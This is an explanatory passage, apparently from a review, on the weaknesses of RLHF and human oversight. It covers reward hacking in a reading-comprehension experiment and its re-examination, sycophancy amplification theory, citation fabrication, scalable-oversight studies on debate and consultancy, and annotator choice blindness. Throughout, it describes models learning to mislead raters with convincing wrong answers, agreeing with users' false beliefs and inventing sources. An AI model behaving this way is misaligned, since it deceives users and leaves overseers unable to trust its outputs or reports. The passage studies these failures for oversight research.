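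A possible explanation is that the training code cut off each story after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not, so on most questions the model being trained could only guess and then defend its guess.

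The reward model could not correct these guesses because it received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper does not discuss the omission of the story.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at a time. They also rewrote the instructions and had the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original model had chosen first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

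To test how much the missing text mattered, they removed the stories again but kept the newer model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking, which they defined as training reward rising while accuracy fell, did not return.

| | Stories cut short and hidden from the reward model | Full stories for both models |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and instructions | Reward rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not tested |
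| Newer model and instructions | Accuracy stays near chance, no reward hacking | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row shows that access to the story greatly affects what the model learns. The left column shows that cutting the stories is not enough to produce reward hacking, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. The older model or its instructions must have contributed, but Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately. Their computing budget allowed only one run at a time, and each took about three days on eight specialized processors.

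Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original concern, because wrong answers can become more convincing without a drop in accuracy. In the original human study, accuracy barely changed while approval rose, and a model whose accuracy stays near chance could in principle have the same effect on people.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing their model's remaining errors were. Suppose people approved its wrong answers at the same rates as in the original study, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. Out of every 100 answers, they would approve about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones after. The total would fall because the model gave fewer wrong answers, even though each one would be more likely to be approved.

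The re-examination also covered only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward model was not given the stories either, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model with it. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit might lead a model to write dense, unreadable code. They did not test this, and in a forum version of their critique they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

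### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers replied in the same forum post that they had deliberately built flaws into the reward models to imitate flawed human supervision. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long article either. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, although the leading companies may have enough computing power to avoid it.

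They also maintained that the sophistry was unintended. They had not told the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving anyone. In their view, the reward models' flaws differed enough from those of real people that the model's success in misleading people counted as a new and unplanned result. But they accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

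The paper's defense of hiding the passage is stronger for the reward model than for the model in training. The human evaluators had the whole passage and still approved many arguments that the model had learned to write for a judge without it. Someone with three minutes to read a long passage may be in much the same position as that judge. But hiding the passage from the model that has to answer does not imitate any human weakness. Without the passage, the model can't work out the right answer, so training can only make its arguments sound more convincing.

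Something similar could happen without a fault in the code, when a question is too hard for the model. The model cannot find the right answer and the rater cannot check the one it gives, so training can improve only the presentation. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment may be a better guide to these questions than to ordinary ones, where a model has enough information to learn to answer correctly.

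The human results remain a valid measurement of the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Nothing in the re-examination suggests that the evaluators' verdicts were recorded or counted wrongly. The dispute is about how often ordinary training would produce such models, and the original experiment provides little evidence on that for the reading task.

### How selection for approval amplifies a bias

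The theory behind the experiment does not depend on the experiment's code. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of RLHF in which training reaches the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimizes.

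Let p be the share of answers that have a certain feature before training, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. After training, the share is

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the starting model's answers with the feature and m₀ is the average among its other answers. The feature becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀ and less common if it is smaller.

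Even a slight bias among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a user believes something false and 20% of the model's answers agree with it. Given one answer that agrees and one that corrects the mistake, raters choose the one that agrees 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that answer's reward is about 0.41 higher. With β = 1, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 27%. With β = 5 it rises to 65%, and with β = 10 to 94%. If raters had instead chosen the correction 60% of the time, training with β = 10 would have reduced the share of agreeing answers to less than 1%.

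The same mathematics applies to wrong answers that are convincing. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, 40% are plainly wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. Raters approve 80% of the right answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones and 80% of the convincingly wrong ones. The developer keeps the approved answers, trains the model to produce the same mixture, and repeats the process. (This matches the formula if the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate and β is the number of rounds.)

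| Rounds of selection | Right | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | False positive rate | Wrong answers approved per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 32% | 16 |
| 1 | 71% | 14% | 14% | 50% | 14 |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 68% | 14 |
| Many | 83% | 0% | 17% | 80% | 13 |

Training makes this model much more accurate, and raters approve slightly fewer wrong answers. But a growing share of the remaining errors are ones raters can't recognize. An improvement in accuracy, like the one Chandna and colleagues found, can therefore occur alongside a higher false positive rate.

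The outcome is worse if raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Suppose 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones are convincing, and raters approve 80% of convincing answers and 20% of the rest, regardless of correctness. Half the answers are right, as before. One round of selection again raises the false positive rate from 32% to 50%, but accuracy stays at 50%, so the number of wrong answers approved per 100 rises from 16 to 25. This resembles the original reading experiment, in which the reward model had no story to check answers against.

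According to the theory, selection can make a feature more common only if the starting model sometimes shows it. Even then, the change is small if the model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because there is little to select from.

Stronger optimization can also reduce the problem. In a hypothetical case, half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the mistake, and 99% of these score 0 while 1% score 5. Under weaker optimization (β = 0.5), the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 60%. Under stronger optimization (β = 2), it drops to 3%, because the few corrections that score 5 outweigh all the other answers. A developer therefore can't tell from a small bias in average scores which way strong optimization will push the model.

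### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that supported the user scored higher on average.

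Next, they had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with users' mistakes more often on the questions where reward models had favored agreement, and correct those mistakes more often on the other questions. Both results match the theory.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than it looks. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers and did not control for length or tone, so the supportive answers may also have sounded warmer or more assertive. The reward models were small, with at most seven billion parameters, and may not resemble those that leading companies use. The experiment also did not measure whether people would believe the selected answers.

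Shapira and colleagues conjecture that trained models would be less sycophantic if people did not rate replies to their own prompts, but they did not test this.

They also derive the smallest correction that would prevent training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. It subtracts (1/β)·ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with the 60% preference, this is about 0.41, which equals the advantage the raters' bias gave those answers. To apply the correction, a developer needs a program that reliably recognizes such agreement. The equivalent correction for convincing errors would need a program that recognizes wrong answers, and a developer who had one would have much less need for human verdicts on correctness.

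### Evidence from other trained models

Truthfulness can also fall before a reward model is involved. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with up to seven billion parameters on about 100,000 human comparisons. The models' accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions fell by an average of 25%. Most of the fall came from the first step, in which the models learned to imitate the answers people had preferred. Researchers who compare a model only before and after its whole training may therefore attribute to the reward a loss that imitation caused. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models immediately before and after reinforcement learning.

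Invented evidence persuaded many of Wen and colleagues' readers, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured how often models fabricate citations. Naboulsi gave 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, but not in the original text predictors as a group.

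Naboulsi also built an automatic rater that scored only surface features of the citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A person who counts references without opening them might make the same choice, but the study had no human raters.

The results do not show that models fabricate citations because training rewarded fabrication. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would increase most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. The models may instead have become better at following instructions, including an instruction to supply sources when they had learned none. Naboulsi therefore answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". To settle it, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the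 number of fabricated citations also changes.

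## Lay judges who research a model's answer and trust it more

Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes to check a model's argument. People might catch more mistakes if they had more time and could question the model or search the web. Several experiments have tested this as part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more than the people in charge of them.

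### People who did better with a model than without one

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, chose questions that experts can answer but that ordinary people and the model often get wrong. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question. Every question in both sets had four options. Participants could ask a chat model anything they liked, and could reset the conversation to clear the model's earlier replies.

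| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Person talking with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone, but only four people answered 100 questions from each set with its help. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who had done far better alone than the others, because the experiment was meant for people who lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do in real oversight. This probably mattered little, because accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

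On MMLU, people's confidence rose more than their accuracy. Alone, they were 54% confident on average and right 57% of the time, while with the model they were 80% confident and right 75% of the time. When the four people's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

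Participants thought careful questioning had helped them. They asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or posed each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions to see whether the model contradicted itself. One wrote that asking for facts first "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

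In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and found a pattern that does not obviously fit this account. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were right most often when they sent none. Resetting the conversation, which should have helped them catch contradictions, was also associated with more wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports a larger gap in a replication by Bowman's team, with 3.6 messages before a right answer and 5.8 before a wrong one.

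Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gain on MMLU. Suppose that people know 43% of the answers and guess among the four options on the rest. Alone, they will score 57%, as Bowman's participants did. If they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and it is right on 57% of those questions, they will score 76%, close to the actual 75%.

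Nobody in this example catches a mistake by the model. The calculation favors the rule because it assumes that people always recognize when they know the answer and that the model does as well on questions that stump people as on the others. But it shows that a person and a model together can beat either one alone simply because each can answer questions the other can't. That advantage will shrink as models improve, and it doesn't prevent errors on questions the person can't answer.

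The longer conversations may also reflect harder questions, which people ask the model more about and more often get wrong. Questioning the model might then have helped even though longer conversations went with worse answers. Suppose people get 90% of easy questions right after two messages. On hard questions, they would get 40% right if they accepted the model's first answer and 60% right after ten messages of cross-examination. The ten-message conversations would still have a higher error rate than the two-message ones.

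The reading questions are a weak test of whether difficulty alone lengthened conversations and caused errors. These questions also varied in difficulty, so if it did, people should have sent more messages before wrong answers here too. Instead, they sent about 4.5 messages before both right and wrong answers. But the five-minute limit left little room for long conversations, and participants could check answers better by asking the model for a quotation and looking it up in the story.

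In a more informative preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people two-option questions that were hard for almost everyone. Participants on their own were right only 55% of the time. Answers were no more accurate after short conversations than after long ones, which counts against the idea that long conversations themselves mislead people. The result fits both other explanations, because when hardly anyone knows the answers, few questions are easy enough to settle quickly.

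The two explanations also overlap, because a question that someone can answer at once is easy for that person. The transcripts therefore make the rule plausible but don't show that cross-examination was useless. All four of Bowman's participants answered the same questions, so it would be fairer to check whether, on each question, those who sent more messages did worse. Randomly limiting some people to a single message would be a better test still.

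### When accepting everything would have scored higher

The preliminary experiment also shows how well people did when their own knowledge helped little. Each participant discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they read a tutorial on the questioning strategies that had seemed to help Bowman's participants.

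The lay judges were right 71% of the time after talking with the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its direct answer.

Participants still caught some of the model's mistakes, ending up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong. In 40 of these cases, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. But the overall score implies that participants also abandoned about 103 of the model's 576 right answers, more than the 72 they gained.

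The participants' verdicts could still be useful to a developer. Participants accepted about 473 right answers and 120 wrong ones, assuming that everyone who didn't reach the right answer when the model was wrong had accepted the model's answer. On that assumption, about 80% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 75% of all the model's answers.

Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did clearly better on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

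### Twenty minutes of research

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues made checking easier. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain who had passed a small version of the task. Each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with its own grammar and dictionaries. In one, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Experts wrote or adapted the questions so that people couldn't find the answers by searching for the exact wording.

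Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and moved the slider again. As before, the researchers told them only that the model was right most of the time. Participants then searched the web without AI for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, and set the slider a final time. They did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total.

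Half the participants also received research guidance, six questions that GPT-4 generated to help them check its answer. For the funeral sentence, the first question was about the exact meaning of the one word that differed between the options.

The guidance did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance scored slightly but significantly lower (72% against 74%). This gap disappeared among the remaining 39, who had clearer instructions and a bonus for correct answers. With or without guidance, participants did not beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

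Part of the reason was poor guidance. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions the model got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Even among the suggestions the model marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. An error in how a model interprets a question may also lead it to suggest checking the wrong facts.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The model's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but this is only a possibility, because the group had just ten people and they were not assigned to it at random.

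### More confidence, even in wrong answers

Participants became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. The published averages imply that someone without guidance who was undecided before reading the answer would typically be about 88% confident in it after reading and researching it if it was right, and 78% confident if it was wrong. Guidance lowered the first figure to about 85% and left the second unchanged.

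It can be reasonable to trust an answer more after failing to find anything wrong with it. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a judge who researches its answers for 20 minutes finds a contradiction for 40% of the wrong ones and, through misunderstandings, 10% of the right ones. When the judge finds no contradiction, the answer is right 82% of the time, so a sensible judge becomes more confident, even when the answer is wrong. If the judge does find one, their confidence should fall to 43%.

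But across all the wrong answers, this judge's confidence falls from 75% to an average of 66%. Average confidence in wrong answers always falls when research is informative and people correctly judge how much it tells them. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they must have treated what they found, or did not find, as better evidence for the model's answer than it was.

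Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias in favor of the model's answer. Participants' explanations partly support this view. Those who had become more confident in a wrong answer often said that their research had not contradicted the model. One person concluded that the model must be right because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another, on a hearsay question, found that the evidence met several exceptions to the rule and saw no reasoning in favor of the other option. A third went through the questions the model suggested, found that the results agreed with its answer, and took this as confirmation.

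A fourth explanation came from a participant who still didn't understand the legal question after researching it. The participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", reasoning that AI is usually correct. Deferring to the AI is sensible for someone who can't evaluate the evidence. If the participant made a mistake, it was becoming more confident after research that hadn't resolved the question.

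The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from having seen the model's answer. All participants worked on the same 12 wrong answers, and a question that misleads GPT-4 may also have misleading search results. If so, people who had never seen the model's answer might also have come to favor the same wrong option. Comparing their confidence on those 12 questions before and after research would help separate confirmation bias from misleading evidence, but would require a group of more than ten people.

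### Debate and consultancy

If people tend to look for support for the one answer they have heard, hearing the case for an opposing answer may help. In a debate, two people or models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for one answer. In most of these experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

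*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used QuALITY stories that the judges could not read. The debaters and consultants, many of them from a university debating team, could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time, and in about half of all consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

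*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar reading task with language models that argued better. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. This time, human judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In further tests with language models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

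Two later studies measured what judges believed beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people assess claims about COVID-19. Debate made them more accurate, while consultancy made them more confident whether or not they were right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

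| Accuracy of human judges | Starting point | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Close to 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Close to 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

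In four of the five comparisons, judges' final scores were about ten points higher with debate. The last result, from Carro and colleagues, is less clear than it looks. Judges improved significantly during the debate, but they had started ten points lower than the consultancy group and had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 judges in one group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point difference in their final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points.

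Judges in both reading experiments could not open the story, so the experiments measure how well people decide between arguments, and the judges' mistakes don't count as automation bias. Recchia's participants had web access, which makes them more similar to raters who could look something up.

### A consultant that is usually right

Michael and colleagues intended a consultant who is wrong half the time as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model tries to deceive the rater on half the questions. This design also gives researchers as many wrong answers as right ones to study. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores only 50%, so any higher score shows some ability to tell right from wrong.

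When a model is usually right, a judge will find it much harder to be more accurate than someone who always agrees with it. If Michael's judges were right in 74% of consultancies overall and 60% of the dishonest ones, they must have been right in about 88% of the honest ones. At those rates, they would be less accurate than someone who always agrees if the consultant were right more than five times in six.

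Judges would probably change their habits, though, because people who expect half the arguments to be false will be more suspicious than people who know the model is usually right.

The wrong answers also differ. When researchers instruct a model to defend a wrong answer, it may do so badly, as GPT-4 did in Michael and colleagues' study. A model that picks the wrong answer itself has usually found some reasoning that leads there, and may defend that answer as well as a right one. Its mistakes also fall on questions that are hard for it, which may be hard for the judge too.

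In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this variant, called open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose. Their judges were weaker language models standing in for people. The model convinced these judges equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When a second model argued for the other side, the judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also slightly more of the right ones. Human judges may behave differently. In Carro's experiments, debate helped people but gave most language-model judges little or no benefit.

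Recchia and colleagues gave people open consultancy and found no improvement when they added guidance. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model where any oversight method had beaten open consultancy, and the later experiment by Carro and colleagues again assigned the consultant its answer. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using such methods in production.

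Debate may lose some of its advantage if judges know which side the model would take when asked directly, because they would start out leaning toward that side, as if a consultant had spoken to them first. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect, and recommend showing judges the model's own answer before a debate to see whether debate keeps its advantage.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure for such tests, as it is for raters. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compares a model's score when it argues for the right answer with its score when it argues for the wrong one. If the gap is small, training on the judge's verdicts does little to reward truthfulness.

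The same idea applies to the experiments with people. Judges accepted about 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones from Michael's human consultants, a gap of 48 points. In Recchia's preliminary experiment, people accepted about 82% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. Someone who always accepts the model's answer has a gap of zero, however often the model is right.

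## Annotators who defend an answer they did not choose

Recchia and colleagues used participants' written explanations to work out why the participants had trusted a wrong answer. A developer might likewise ask annotators to justify their choices, to check how carefully they read. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked annotators to explain choices they had not made, to test how closely such reasons depend on the choice.

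The method comes from research on faces. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 120 people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants objected immediately to 13% of the 354 swaps and had detected no more than 26% even after an interview. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

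### The swapped answers

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They saw the two answers side by side and clicked on the one they preferred. After ten of the 20 choices, they had to explain their choice on a new page, which showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." In four of these ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. The page did not label the answer A or B or show the other one.

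Annotators pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 annotators pointed out none. A swap counted as noticed only if the annotator wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected, so criticizing the answer was not enough.

One annotator chose an answer that explained the name "morning star" for Lucifer by referring to Venus. The next page showed the answer the annotator had rejected, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the annotator praised its "specific and accurate information".

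Wu had four language-model raters compare each reason with both answers to find out what it was about. The raters were not told whether the annotator had noticed the swap. Three more raters then rechecked the reasons that seemed to describe the swapped answer, and a manual check settled borderline cases.

| What the written reason referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
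| The answer the annotator had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly defended the swapped answer. More than a third described the answer the annotator had chosen. For example, one annotator praised details about Columbus that did not appear in the text on the page. These annotators may have written from memory without reading the page, or they may have noticed the swap and ignored it. The vague reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", would fit almost any answer. There is no matching count for pages without a swap, so these reasons may only reflect how hurried annotators write.

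### Unnoticed or unreported

People can notice a swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between color photographs on a computer and swapped eight choices for each person. Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, they looked through all the pairs and picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention, which suggests surprise. Ten people had said nothing during the task, and nine of them explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

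In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, participants picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Participants who don't report a swap may therefore have noticed it or missed it, depending on the material. Short AI answers, read once among dozens of others, may be as hard to remember as the faces.

The two studies also counted reports of swaps differently. Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation that clearly referred to the original choice as a report. If Wu had done the same, the rate would have been as high as 43.5% instead of 9%. Nine of the annotators who had pointed out no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire after the task. Annotators who suspected a misclick also had little to gain from telling an employer.

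The annotators probably didn't care much about many of their choices. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some may also have changed their minds when they saw the other answer again. People have little reason to insist on their first choice when both answers are mediocre.

The sample was also small. Wu gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is correct only if the 200 trials were independent. Since 11 people made all 18 reports, the true margin is somewhat wider. Professional annotators may behave differently, especially on platforms that keep both answers on the screen.

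The behavior only partly fits the definition of automation bias. Annotators went along with a false statement from the software, but they could check it only against their own memory. Those who defended the swapped answer resemble the engineering students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow because the aid's diagnosis implied one.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models that might replace human annotators. After each model had chosen an answer and explained why, it received a calm message falsely stating that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the conversation included the model's choice but not its reasoning, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models gave in much more often to open disagreement. When the message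 said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. A developer can avoid both problems by recording the first verdict and ending the conversation.

### Labels that change without a swap

The same precaution protects human labels. Real annotation systems do not swap answers, and an ordinary system would have stored the annotator's choice at the first click, before showing the page that asked for reasons, so all 200 labels would have matched what the annotators chose. Wu's argument that people who notice a swap but stay silent "produce the same corrupted training signal" would be true only if the system replaced the original label with the one on the later page.

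The 91% therefore shows that annotators were often weakly committed to their choices and ready to trust what the screen showed, not that 91% of the labels were wrong. If faulty software mixed up the answers, few annotators would report it. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-made ratings, that went undetected for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Showing annotators their recorded choices one at a time would be a poor way to catch such a bug in human data.

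Asking people the same question twice is a better way to measure how unstable their labels are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people, who compared chatbot answers to their own questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

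If each person leans toward one answer in every pair and independently picks the other 20% of the time, the two choices will match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, as they did here. By the same calculation, people went against their own leaning about 15% of the time on clear choices and 29% on slight ones. These are rough figures from a small group, and they concern taste, since the answers differed in how they used personal information. People may be more consistent when one answer is plainly wrong.

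In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

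Wu then tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 training comparisons from HH-RLHF and switched the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu trained two small models on this data, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons.

The study measures the reward signal as the preferred answer's average lead in score over the rejected one. On a curve fitted to the results, this lead halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, fell much more slowly.

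The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this difference. If raters pick the right answer 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, that answer leads by 2.2 points. Random flips shrink the lead, but the right answer stays ahead until half of the labels are flipped.

| Labels flipped | Right answer's lead in the example | Fall in accuracy, Wu's smaller model | Share of its advantage over guessing lost |
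|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | – | – |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points | 100% |

The last column is there because a drop of 4.5 points is larger than it sounds. The smaller model was right on only about 67% of test pairs to begin with, and guessing gets 50%, so the drop erases about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. A developer who sees accuracy fall from 67% to 63% may not realize this. The model trained with 30% of labels flipped also disagreed with the original model on about 20% of test pairs, although any two training runs would produce some disagreement.

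Other experiments also found a gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, which flipped about a quarter of all the labels, and a reward model's benchmark score fell from 84% to 76%. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The models' predictions moved toward 50%, and in one dataset this reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success rates from 0.183 to 0.086.

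It may not do much harm in training either. In the formula Shapira and colleagues analyzed, a developer can make up for halved rewards by optimizing twice as hard (doubling β). Training would probably take longer, since *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that it is slow when a reward model scores the starting model's answers almost equally, even if it ranks them accurately. More data also helps. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), reward models kept improving in much the same way when simulated noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons.

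To check the practical effect, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the original reward model, which was trained without added flips. The more labels had been flipped, the less the picks improved on a random choice. At 50% they were no better than random, which was inevitable because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Each damaged model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of answers grew, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer therefore can't use a rising reward as evidence of better answers.

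Wu suggests that unstable labels might bring real datasets close to the point where the reward signal halves. But the experiment added flips to a dataset that already contained whatever instability its annotators had. The thresholds of 16.3% and 32.6% count only the added errors, so they aren't directly comparable with the 20% estimated from repeated choices.

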